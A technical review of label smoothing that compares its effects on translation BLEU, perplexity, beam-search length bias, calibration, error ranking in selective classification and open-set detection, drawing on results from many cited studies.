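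### Higher BLEU with worse perplexity

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, a network built from attention layers, which let each position use information directly from the others. Its training used uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1. The paper compares three smoothing rates on English-to-German development data. The last column of the table below shows the largest increase in perplexity that smoothing alone should cause.

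| ε | BLEU | Perplexity | Increase in perplexity | Largest expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 4.67 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 25.8 | 4.92 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 5.47 | 17% | 25% |

At the optimum for smoothed labels, a model gives a token with true probability q a probability of (1 − ε)q + ε/K, which is at least 0.9q when ε = 0.1. The token's log-probability therefore falls by at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. With a vocabulary of 37,000, ε/K is 0.0000027, so almost every plausible token loses nearly a tenth of its probability. The tokens keep the same order, so BLEU should not fall.

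The measured increases are smaller than the limits, probably because smoothing also improved the fit. The limits come from comparing a perfect model with a smoothed copy of itself, but a real network trained on one-hot labels makes errors that regularisation can reduce.

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found almost exactly the predicted loss. They trained Transformers with and without smoothing to translate between English and German and between Chinese and Japanese. In all four directions, smoothing at 0.1 lowered the average log-probability per token of the human translation by 0.10 or 0.11.

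Large changes in a language model's perplexity can have little effect on speech recognition errors. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) varied the temperature of a language model that helps a speech recogniser choose between transcripts. On one test set, the model's perplexity ranged from 33.8 to 134.9, but the word error rate stayed between 4.02 and 4.14 per cent. This is partly because the experimenters readjusted the language model's weight at each temperature, and a larger weight can largely undo the flattening caused by a higher temperature.

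### Does calibration explain the BLEU gain?

Beam search multiplies probabilities, so it might work better when they are accurate. Müller and colleagues tested whether this explains the Transformer's higher BLEU with label smoothing. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of next-token predictions, always giving the network the correct preceding tokens. The ECE was 0.056 with one-hot targets and 0.019 with smoothing at 0.1. Temperature scaling with T = 1.13 lowered the one-hot network's ECE to 0.018, about the same as the smoothed network's.

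Better calibration accounts for only part of the smoothed network's gain in BLEU. Raising the one-hot network's temperature improved its BLEU slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed network. Any change to the smoothed network's temperature made both its calibration and its BLEU worse. The rest of the gain must come from differences in how the networks rank tokens, as the greedy decoding results in speech also suggest.

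The one-hot network also gave the human translations a higher likelihood at every temperature. Temperature scaling can't reverse label smoothing exactly. If the true probabilities of two words are 0.7 and 0.3, smoothing lowers them to about 0.63 and 0.27 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. A temperature below 1 would remove most of the probability added to the other words, but it would also widen the ratio between the original two.

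### The confidence penalty

Instead of changing the targets, one can reward uncertainty directly. The confidence penalty that Pereyra and colleagues tested subtracts the entropy of the prediction from the ordinary loss, with a weight β:

loss = H(q, p) − β H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

Up to a constant, the confidence penalty adds β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to u, while label smoothing penalises the divergence from u to p. The direction matters most for very confident predictions. With ten classes and the wrong ones sharing their probability equally, a probability of 0.99 for the correct class gives a divergence of 3.8 nats for label smoothing and 2.2 for the confidence penalty. At 0.999999, the divergences are 12.1 and 2.3. The confidence penalty's divergence can never exceed ln K because it weights each class by its predicted probability and so almost ignores classes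 near zero. Label smoothing weights all classes equally, so its divergence has no upper limit.

Pereyra and colleagues compared both methods on speech, translation and word prediction. Their datasets included TIMIT, a small speech dataset that they scored by the error rate on individual speech sounds, and Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Uniform smoothing | Unigram smoothing | Confidence penalty |
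|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, word error rate (%) | 14.2 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| TIMIT, sound error rate (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | – | 22.0 |
| English–German without dropout, BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | – | 22.52 |
| English–German with dropout, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.57 | 23.4 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 |

Label smoothing did better on speech recognition, while the confidence penalty did better on Penn Treebank. In translation, both methods raised BLEU by more than a point in a network without dropout but barely raised it in a network with dropout, so smoothing and dropout evidently reduce much of the same overfitting.

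Label smoothing improved perplexity on Penn Treebank but worsened it for the Transformer. These results are compatible if the Penn Treebank baseline was overfitting badly, so that the benefit of a better fit outweighed the effect of lowering each probability by a tenth.

Unigram smoothing is the class-frequency version that the Inception paper proposed but didn't test. Its scores here are within 0.3 of those for uniform smoothing, so the benefit is small at best. It has the practical advantage of giving zero probability to tokens that never occur as labels, such as the start-of-sequence marker. Uniform smoothing gives these tokens some probability, so Pereyra and colleagues had to block those outputs on the Wall Street Journal task.

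### Is label smoothing special?

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, put the two methods at opposite ends of one family. For a parameter α between 0 and 1, the penalty is

J(u, p) = [(1 − α) G(u) + α G(p) − G((1 − α)u + αp)] / [α(1 − α)]

where G is the negative entropy. As α approaches 0, the penalty becomes the confidence penalty, and as it approaches 1, it becomes the label smoothing term. Intermediate values give new regularisers.

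Meister and colleagues trained translation models with many combinations of α and penalty weight, and picked the best on validation data. The table shows BLEU scores on the test data, with their penalty weights for tuned smoothing converted to ε. WMT is a large translation dataset, and the other two are translated talks.

| Task | None | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Tuned smoothing (ε) | Confidence penalty | Best of family |
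|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, WMT | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.7 (0.26) | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| German–English, IWSLT | 35.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 (0.33) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| French–English, MTTT | 35.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 (0.41) | 37.4 | 37.6 |
| Japanese–English, MTTT | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.2 (0.49) | 15.9 | 15.9 |

(The paper gives the French–English gain at ε = 0.1 as 0.8, which doesn't match its own scores of 35.2 and 36.5, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.)

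Choosing a better smoothing rate usually mattered more than choosing a different regulariser. Tuning ε raised scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points over the standard setting. The best alternative added at most a further 0.3, and on Japanese–English tuned smoothing scored highest. Scores typically varied by less than 0.1 between random seeds, so some of the small differences are probably real, but the wider family of regularisers also had an extra parameter to tune. Pereyra and colleagues had found that smoothing did slightly better than the confidence penalty in translation, but they had tried only three weights for the penalty.

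BLEU tracked the average entropy of a model's predictions more closely than it tracked α. It rose with entropy up to a point and then fell, whichever regulariser produced the entropy. Label smoothing was still harder to tune, because it worked well over a narrower range of weights.

Meister and colleagues also recommend the alternatives because the label smoothing penalty has no upper limit, so the model can never give an ungrammatical word zero probability. The Japanese–English result shows, however, that this does not necessarily lower BLEU.

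Label smoothing matters more when translations are sampled from a model than when they are found by beam search. For a convolutional network on German–English, the lowest-entropy models averaged 26.0 BLEU with random sampling, while the highest-entropy models averaged 1.5. With a beam of five, the same groups scored 34.3 and 34.6. A model at the smoothed optimum for ε = 0.1 draws about a tenth of its sampled tokens from the uniform distribution, so only 12 per cent of 20-token sentences would contain none of these random tokens, which beam search almost never selects.

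### Why smoothing favours short outputs

Losing a tenth of each probability has a side effect on whole sentences, as Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show. Ignoring the tiny ε/K term, the score of an output with T tokens is

Σ ln p(y_t) ≈ Σ ln q(y_t) + T ln(1 − ε)

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.105 nats. A translation ten tokens longer than another must therefore be 2.9 times as probable under the true distribution for the model to assign both the same probability.

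The same reasoning implies a maximum translation length. Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least ε/K, including the end-of-sequence token at the first position, which would produce an empty translation. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, this minimum is 0.0000031. A translation with 121 tokens has a probability of at most about 0.9¹²¹, or 0.0000029, so the empty translation is more probable than it whatever the input. At ε = 0.2, this happens at only 54 tokens. These limits assume perfect training, an exhaustive search and no adjustment for length.

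In real models, an empty translation becomes more probable than the human one at much shorter lengths. The average log-probabilities reported by Shi and colleagues imply a crossover at about 18 tokens with label smoothing and 22 without. When they translated 200 German sentences into English with a beam of 512, 52.5 per cent of the outputs were empty with smoothing and 43.0 per cent without.

Smoothing therefore worsens the problem but is not its main cause. Shi and colleagues trace much of it to the end-of-sequence token. Because sentences of every length share this token, the network has trouble giving it a very low probability at the start. When they gave each length its own end token, the share of empty German–English translations fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent, even with smoothing on all other tokens.

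Liang and colleagues corrected the bias after training by subtracting a small amount δ from every token's probability, setting negative results to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. In theory, setting δ = ε/K exactly undoes the smoothing. They tested the method on translation from English into four languages.

| Target language | Beam 4, one-hot | Beam 4, smoothed | Beam 200, one-hot | Beam 200, smoothed | Beam 200, δ = ε/K | Beam 200, best δ |
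|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.2 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| German | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 38.9 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Chinese | 28.6 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

Widening the beam lowered scores for both kinds of model, but more for the smoothed ones. In German, the drop was 2.1 points with one-hot targets and 2.8 with smoothing. The theoretical correction removed most of the extra drop for German but little of it for Chinese. The largest gains came from a δ a thousand times the theoretical value, which discards every token with a probability below 0.3 per cent. At that strength, the method prunes unlikely words in general rather than just reversing smoothing.

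The bias is easy to avoid in practice with length normalisation, a common adjustment that divides a candidate's log-probability by its number of tokens, T. This reduces T ln(1 − ε) to ln(1 − ε), which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't favour short ones. Liang and colleagues deliberately left the adjustment out. Meister and colleagues used it, and the original Transformer used a weaker one with a beam of only 4.

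The same discount affects calibration at the level of sentences. Liang and colleagues added up the probabilities of the 200 outputs that beam search returned and compared the total with how often the human translation was among them. For German, the smoothed model's total was 3.1 per cent, although the outputs included the human translation 13.6 per cent of the time. The one-hot model's total was 9.7 per cent, much closer to the actual frequency. This result and Müller and colleagues' finding that smoothing improves calibration can both be true, although Liang and colleagues say they conflict. Müller and colleagues scored single tokens, where slight underconfidence has little effect, but it compounds over a sentence. Losing a tenth of the probability at each token would produce the ratio of 3.1 to 9.7 after about eleven tokens.

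### Other measurements and newer variants

Standard label smoothing usually improves BLEU, but the gain varies widely. With narrow beams, the results above range from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.4. On German–English talks from IWSLT, *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018) reports a gain of 0.32, about a quarter of what Meister and colleagues found on the same dataset. The paper's own method, which discourages abrupt changes in probability within a sentence, gained 1.16 alone and 1.27 with label smoothing.

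One newer approach varies the amount of smoothing with the model's confidence. *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports gains of 0.35 to 0.79 points over standard smoothing on four language pairs. On Chinese–English, standard smoothing added 0.33 points and the adaptive version added another 0.72.

Label smoothing can also affect later training. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) fine-tuned translation models on losses other than cross-entropy. These losses clearly improved models trained on one-hot targets but sometimes made models trained with label smoothing worse, unless the new loss also included smoothing.

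Uniform smoothing at 0.1 is still used for new tasks. *FEA-SLT* (2026), a system that translates videos of sign language into text, scored 26.38 BLEU with it and 25.54 without. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies smoothing when fine-tuning the speech recogniser Whisper, but does not report results without it.

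## Confidence: better calibration, worse detection of errors

The effect of label smoothing on confidence is easier to check in image classifiers than in translation models. An image classifier makes one prediction per image, with a single confidence, while a translation model's confidence in a sentence is a product over many tokens. Smoothing usually brings an image classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy, but it also makes wrong predictions harder to tell from right ones.

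### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Müller and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of two image classifiers. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.150 with one-hot targets and 0.024 with smoothing at ε = 0.05. For an Inception-v4 on ImageNet, smoothing at ε = 0.1 reduced the ECE from 0.071 to 0.035. Temperature scaling of the one-hot networks gave slightly lower ECEs, 0.021 and 0.022 respectively. Inception-v4 was equally accurate with both kinds of target, so its calibration improved only because its confidence changed.

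Anyone with held-out labelled data can also rescale a smoothed network. Müller and colleagues give no figures for smoothed image classifiers after rescaling, but two later studies do. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-32 networks on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts sorted by topic. They repeated each experiment five times. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained larger ResNets for 800 epochs without data augmentation and report one figure per setting. One of their datasets, STL-10, contains photographs in ten classes.

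The table gives the ECE in per cent, so Müller and colleagues' 0.150 appears as 15.0. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling.

| Data | ε | One-hot | One-hot, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | – | Müller and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | – | Müller and colleagues |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 3.03 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 1.35 | Wang and colleagues |
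| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 6.43 | 0.95 | 2.72 | 2.54 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 19.53 | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.37 | Wang and colleagues |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 20.82 | 3.11 | 5.85 | 5.22 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 5.13 | 1.41 | 3.78 | 1.89 | Guo, Ross and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 9.89 | 5.56 | 6.73 | 6.52 | Guo, Ross and colleagues |
| STL-10 | 0.05 | 10.51 | 1.30 | 12.51 | 2.12 | Guo, Ross and colleagues |

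Without temperature scaling, smoothing lowers the ECE in every row except STL-10. But the one-hot network with temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in all nine rows. Its lead over the scaled smoothed network is negligible in one row, the CIFAR-100 runs of Wang and colleagues, where the 0.02-point difference is far smaller than the spread between runs. The ECE also depends on how predictions are binned (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review). Guo, Ross and colleagues used 20 bins and the other two studies used 15, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between studies.

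Wang and colleagues picked the ε with the lowest ECE on the test data, so their unscaled results, if anything, overstate how much smoothing improves calibration. The best ε ranged from 0.01 on SVHN, where the network was 95 per cent accurate, to 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where it was 64 per cent accurate. When they trained on larger parts of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose and the best ε fell, as expected of a method that fixes the target confidence in advance.

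On STL-10, smoothing overcorrected and left the network underconfident before temperature scaling. The best temperature was 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities. Smoothing could also overcorrect recent architectures, since the 2026 review reports that they are often better calibrated without any correction than the networks that first drew attention to overconfidence.

Smoothing also improves calibration on damaged images, at least compared with no correction. On noisy and blurred CIFAR-10 images, Zhou and colleagues found an ECE of 0.260 with one-hot targets and 0.158 with smoothing, which is still large. They did not test temperature scaling on these images.

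### Why smoothed networks gain less from scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can correct a network that is overconfident everywhere, but not one that is too confident on some images and too cautious on others. Suppose a network is right 98 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.94, and 50 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.60. Lowering the temperature would raise both confidences, correcting the first but making the second worse.

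Wang and colleagues saw a similar result on CIFAR-10. The best temperature for their smoothed network was 0.96, so scaling changed almost nothing, yet the network remained overconfident on the images where its confidence was lowest. They also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin and so can raise confidence in some bins and lower it in others. This reduced the smoothed network's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.94 per cent, close to the one-hot network's 0.74. The gap also nearly closed on SVHN and 20 Newsgroups, but it widened on CIFAR-100, where the smoothed network's ECE was 2.01 per cent and the one-hot network's was 1.27.

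They suggest this happens because smoothing removes information about how hard each image is. To test this, they recorded the epoch from which the network classified each training image correctly until the end of training. Networks tend to learn easy images early and hard ones late. With one-hot targets, the images' highest logits varied widely and partly reflected this order. With smoothing, these logits were close together, which made it difficult to distinguish images learned early from those learned late.

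After each epoch, Wang and colleagues computed the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve. With smoothing, this minimum fell at first, then began to rise at about the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It rose earlier and further for larger ε. They suggest that by then the network is fitting the hard images while the smoothed targets limit its confidence on the easy ones.

They also tried an "inverse focal loss", which does the opposite of a confidence penalty. It multiplies −ln p(y) by a power of (1 + p(y)), giving more weight to images the network already classifies confidently. This mostly made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So a network's overconfidence after training doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated it can become.

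Guo, Ross and colleagues give a different explanation for the loss after scaling. Smoothing draws the features of each class into a tighter cluster, part of a pattern known as neural collapse. The features of a misclassified test image then tend to lie close to the centre of the wrong cluster, where the network's confidence is high. They tracked this process in a network on CIFAR-10 but did not test whether it accounts for the differences in the table. Both explanations imply that right and wrong predictions get similar confidence, a problem that the ECE can miss altogether.

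### Coverage, risk and the ranking of errors

In selective classification, the classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and a person or another system handles those inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and should also lower risk if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

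Calibration does not guarantee this, as the earlier example of a constant confidence of 0.8 showed. The table compares that classifier (B) with another that also gets 80 of 100 images right (A):

| Classifier | Confidence | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 80 | 76 |
| A | 0.20 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |

Both have an ECE of zero. At 80 per cent coverage, keeping only A's confident predictions gives a risk of 4/80, or 5 per cent. B's confidences don't distinguish between images, so its risk stays at 20 per cent. Squaring all of A's confidences would ruin its calibration but leave its risk at every coverage unchanged.

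*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference with a standard decomposition of the expected cross-entropy into three parts. The calibration loss measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same score. The third part is the uncertainty in the labels themselves, which no classifier can remove. A and B both have zero calibration loss. If the images are the same and A's two groups reflect their true difficulty, B has a grouping loss of 0.24 nats when each prediction is counted only as right or wrong.

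They then tested how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions in three kinds of network, with three runs each. One measure is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 50 per cent). The other is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better.

| Data | Network | AUROC, one-hot (%) | AUROC, smoothed (%) | Average risk, one-hot (%) | Average risk, smoothed (%) |
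|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 90.1 | 81.4 | 0.95 | 2.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.1 | 83.6 | 0.48 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.1 | 82.8 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 8.91 | 11.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 88.5 | 86.8 | 4.68 | 5.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.2 | 85.5 | 6.61 | 7.14 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing roughly tripled the average risk, although accuracy changed by less than half a point. At a threshold loose enough to accept 95 per cent of the correct predictions, the ResNet-110 accepted 43 per cent of the errors when trained with one-hot targets and 46 per cent when trained with smoothing. Because this difference is small, the large drop in AUROC must come mainly from stricter thresholds, which accept only the most confident predictions and which people use when mistakes are serious.

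Training can lower confidence without doing this much harm. Focal loss also improved calibration in these experiments, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was never more than a point below that of ordinary cross-entropy. However, in the calibration study by Wang and colleagues, focal loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5 to 87.8 per cent.

Temperature scaling does little to fix a poor confidence ranking. With more than two classes, it can change which of two images has the higher confidence, because its effect depends on whether an image has one close rival class or many distant ones. But in tests by Zhu and colleagues, even the best possible temperature improved the one-hot networks' AUROC by less than 0.3 points, and a temperature fitted on validation data made it slightly worse.

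### ImageNet, Cityscapes and sketches

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison at larger scale and varied only ε. On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they trained a network to assign every pixel to a class such as "road" or "sidewalk". They left out mixup and CutMix, since these also soften the labels.

At full coverage, the smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors. As coverage fell, the one-hot networks came to make fewer, and the gap grew with ε. The difference was largest at strict thresholds. With the error rate on ImageNet limited to 1 per cent, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image. In one Cityscapes scene, both kinds of network labelled part of the sidewalk as road, but only the smoothed one ranked those pixels among its most confident predictions.

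The same pattern appeared in smaller tests on CIFAR-100 (with a DenseNet), film reviews, and two tables of customer data. The effect was weaker on the customer data, even at an ε of 0.6. Xia and colleagues suggest that such data are easier to fit, but warn that there were too few errors to estimate the risk precisely.

They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same thousand classes. The networks had never trained on sketches and made many more mistakes on them, so a good confidence measure would accept few sketches. The table shows what each network accepted at 10 per cent coverage, or 9,088 images. The last column combines the two kinds of image.

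| Network | ε | Photographs accepted | Errors (%) | Sketches accepted | Errors (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 7,940 | 1.2 | 1,148 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3 | 1,666 | 17.8 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3 | 2,280 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8 | 2,362 | 27.4 | 10.0 |
| ViT-S | 0 | 8,529 | 1.1 | 559 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| ViT-S | 0.1 | 8,229 | 1.9 | 859 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
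| ViT-S | 0.2 | 7,927 | 2.5 | 1,161 | 13.9 | 3.9 |
| ViT-S | 0.3 | 7,618 | 3.3 | 1,470 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

At the usual ε of 0.1, the ResNet-50's error rate on the accepted photographs rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent, and its total number of accepted errors rose from 168 to 470. Each row describes a single trained network, so some of the difference could be due to chance. But errors increase with each increase in ε for both architectures, and the increase on photographs alone is about five times the standard error due to the choice of images.

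These results may help explain why, in earlier large comparisons of published ImageNet networks, some very accurate classifiers were surprisingly bad at giving their mistakes lower confidence than their correct predictions. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of many of these networks, including EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt, although some of the papers never mention it. Smoothing is unlikely to be the only cause, because several of these recipes also use mixup, which worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence in all three CIFAR-10 networks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

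### How smoothing disturbs the ranking

A perfect fit to the smoothed targets would leave the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. Xia and colleagues argue that label smoothing harms the ranking when the fit is imperfect, and they attribute this to the gradients.

Take an input whose true class probabilities are r(k), and average the gradient over labels drawn with those probabilities. Under one-hot training, the gradient on the logit of class k is p(k) − r(k). Under label smoothing it is p(k) − (1 − ε) r(k) − ε/K. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part due to smoothing:

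ε [r(k) − 1/K]

A positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down. For the class the network predicts, r(k) is the probability that the prediction is right, so the push depends on that probability and not on how confident the network is.

Suppose a network is equally confident in its predictions for two ImageNet images, but one prediction has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the other only 30 per cent. Relative to one-hot training, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the top logit by 0.095 per unit of learning rate for the reliable prediction and by 0.030 for the doubtful one, about a third as much. If another class has a true probability of 0.6 for the second image, smoothing lowers that class's logit by 0.060, so the doubtful prediction's lead over that class increases relative to one-hot training.

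The argument compares two gradients at the same logits. The two networks' logits differ after a few training steps, so the argument gives the direction of the effect but not its eventual size. It also implies that, among predictions with equal softmax confidence, a smoothed network should have higher top logits when it is wrong than when it is right. Xia and colleagues checked this on new images and found it in the smoothed ResNet-50, and less clearly in ViT-S and the Cityscapes network. In the one-hot ResNet-50, the top logits of right and wrong predictions were about the same.

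### Repairing the ranking with logit normalisation

If the size of the top logit reveals something about errors that the softmax confidence does not, a different score could use it. Xia and colleagues tested logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed in 2024 for networks that have already finished training. One subtracts the mean logit from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of their overall size:

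score = max v(k) / [Σ |v(k)|^m]^(1/m), where v(k) = z(k) − mean logit

The exponent m is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on validation data. The score replaces the softmax confidence for deciding which inputs to accept, but it doesn't change the predicted class.

This helps because adding the same amount to every v(k) changes the score but not the softmax confidence. If all the v(k) are positive and v_max is the largest, the score equals 1 / [Σ (v(k)/v_max)^m]^(1/m). Adding the same positive amount to every v(k) moves the ratios below 1 closer to 1, so the sum grows and the score falls. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the score is therefore lower for those with a higher top logit, which in a smoothed network are more often errors.

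This proof is limited because subtracting the mean cancels any shift shared by all K logits, and about half of real logits may be negative anyway. In practice, the important shift is one shared by the few largest logits, which dominate both the softmax and the score. For example, with ten classes, two leading logits of 10 and 8 and the rest at 0, the softmax confidence is 0.881. Raising the two leading logits to 12 and 10 leaves the confidence at 0.881 to three decimal places, but with m = 5 the normalised score drops from 0.956 to 0.945.

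Normalisation brought the smoothed networks' error at low coverage close to that of the one-hot networks on both ImageNet and Cityscapes, and the smoothed networks kept their slightly lower error at full coverage. It made little difference to the one-hot networks, as the explanation implies. In one street scene, a large misclassified area remained among the most confident predictions even after normalisation. The normalised score is also not a probability, so a user who needs calibrated confidences has to obtain them separately.

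### Does smoothing amplify errors?

Zhou and colleagues blame the overconfident errors on one part of the loss. They split the penalty on the correct logit according to which classes score below it and which score above it:

penalty = (ε/K) Σ_below [z(y) − z(k)] + (ε/K) Σ_above [z(y) − z(k)]

They call the first sum "regularization" and the second, which is zero when the network is right, "error amplification". With ten classes and ε = 0.1, if the correct logit is 2, one wrong logit is 4 and the other eight are 0, the first sum is 0.16 and the second is −0.02.

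MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, penalises the top logit instead of the correct one. To show that "error amplification" does harm, the MaxSup paper reports results for DeiT-Small trained on ImageNet with different parts of label smoothing's penalty.

| Added to one-hot cross-entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.21 |
| Full label smoothing penalty | 75.91 |
| "Regularization" only | 75.98 |
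| "Error amplification" only, averaged over the classes above | 73.63 |
| "Error amplification" only, top class | 73.69 |
| MaxSup | 76.12 |

Removing the supposedly harmful term improves accuracy by 0.07 points. This could easily be chance, because accuracy with label smoothing has a standard deviation of 0.16 points in the same paper's repeated runs of DeiT-Small.

The experiment behind the drop to 73.63 used a much stronger term than label smoothing contains, so the drop is less convincing than it looks. Each separate term is weighted by ε divided by the number of classes in its sum, whereas label smoothing uses ε/K, where K is the total number of classes. When only one class outranks the correct one on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the tested term is a thousand times as strong as the original. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that rewarding a wrong class's lead is harmful at that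 strength.

Even on a wrong prediction, as noted earlier, the full smoothed loss still raises the correct logit, only less than one-hot training does. The gap between the two leading logits shows how the methods compare. Let w be the wrong class in the lead and y the correct one. If training could adjust the logits directly, each step would shrink the gap between them at a rate equal to the gradient on z(w) minus the gradient on z(y):

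- One-hot: 1 + p(w) − p(y)
- Label smoothing: 1 + p(w) − p(y) − ε
- MaxSup: 1 + p(w) − p(y) + ε

In the ten-class example, p(w) is 0.78 and p(y) is 0.11, so the rates are 1.67, 1.57 and 1.77. Label smoothing closes the gap about 6 per cent more slowly than one-hot training. Whenever the network is wrong, p(w) exceeds p(y), so the fractional slowdown is less than ε.

A weaker correction could still disturb the ranking, and the analysis agrees with that of Xia and colleagues on this point. In their version for one-hot labels, smoothing adds ε(1 − 1/K) to the gradient on the top logit when the prediction is right and −ε/K when it is wrong, so only right predictions lose confidence. MaxSup applies the same downward push in both cases, so it might preserve the ranking better, but Zhou and colleagues do not measure risk at different levels of coverage in their main experiments. Their evidence for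 higher accuracy is stronger. In the repeated DeiT-Small runs, MaxSup beat smoothing by 0.41 points, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.16.

### Inputs from unknown classes

A deployed classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes. Open-set recognition is the task of rejecting these inputs while still classifying the rest. Zhu and colleagues explain that the best rule for this differs from the best rule for avoiding errors. To avoid errors, a classifier should decline an input when even the most likely class has a low probability, whereas to reject unknown classes, it should decline an input that is more typical of unknown data than of known data, after accounting for how common each is.

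A one-dimensional example shows the difference between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two known classes follow bell curves of width 1, centred at −2 and 2. An input at 0 is equally likely to come from either class, so a classifier should decline to classify it. An input at 10 is far from all the training data, but the class centred at 2 is still overwhelmingly more likely than the other, so the confidence is almost exactly 1. A threshold on confidence therefore rejects the ambiguous input and accepts the unfamiliar one. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues found that several scores designed to catch unfamiliar inputs were worse than plain softmax confidence at detecting errors.

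Smoothing can help a classifier detect images from unknown classes. In *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) used the penultimate-layer features, the activations that feed the network's last layer, instead of the softmax. They averaged the feature vectors of each known class, measured each test image's distance to the nearest average, and counted the image as unknown if that distance was large. The AUROC here is the probability that an unknown image is further from its nearest average than a known image is, averaged over three runs. The last column shows results with weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, instead of smoothing.

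| Known classes | Unknown classes | One-hot | Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 100 from Tiny ImageNet | Another 100 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 35 aircraft families | Another 35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Smoothing improved detection of images from new classes in four of the five tests, by up to 0.19, and changed accuracy on the known classes by about a point at most. These gains are consistent with the poorer ranking of errors, because detecting new classes is a different task and the score used for it depends on distances between features.

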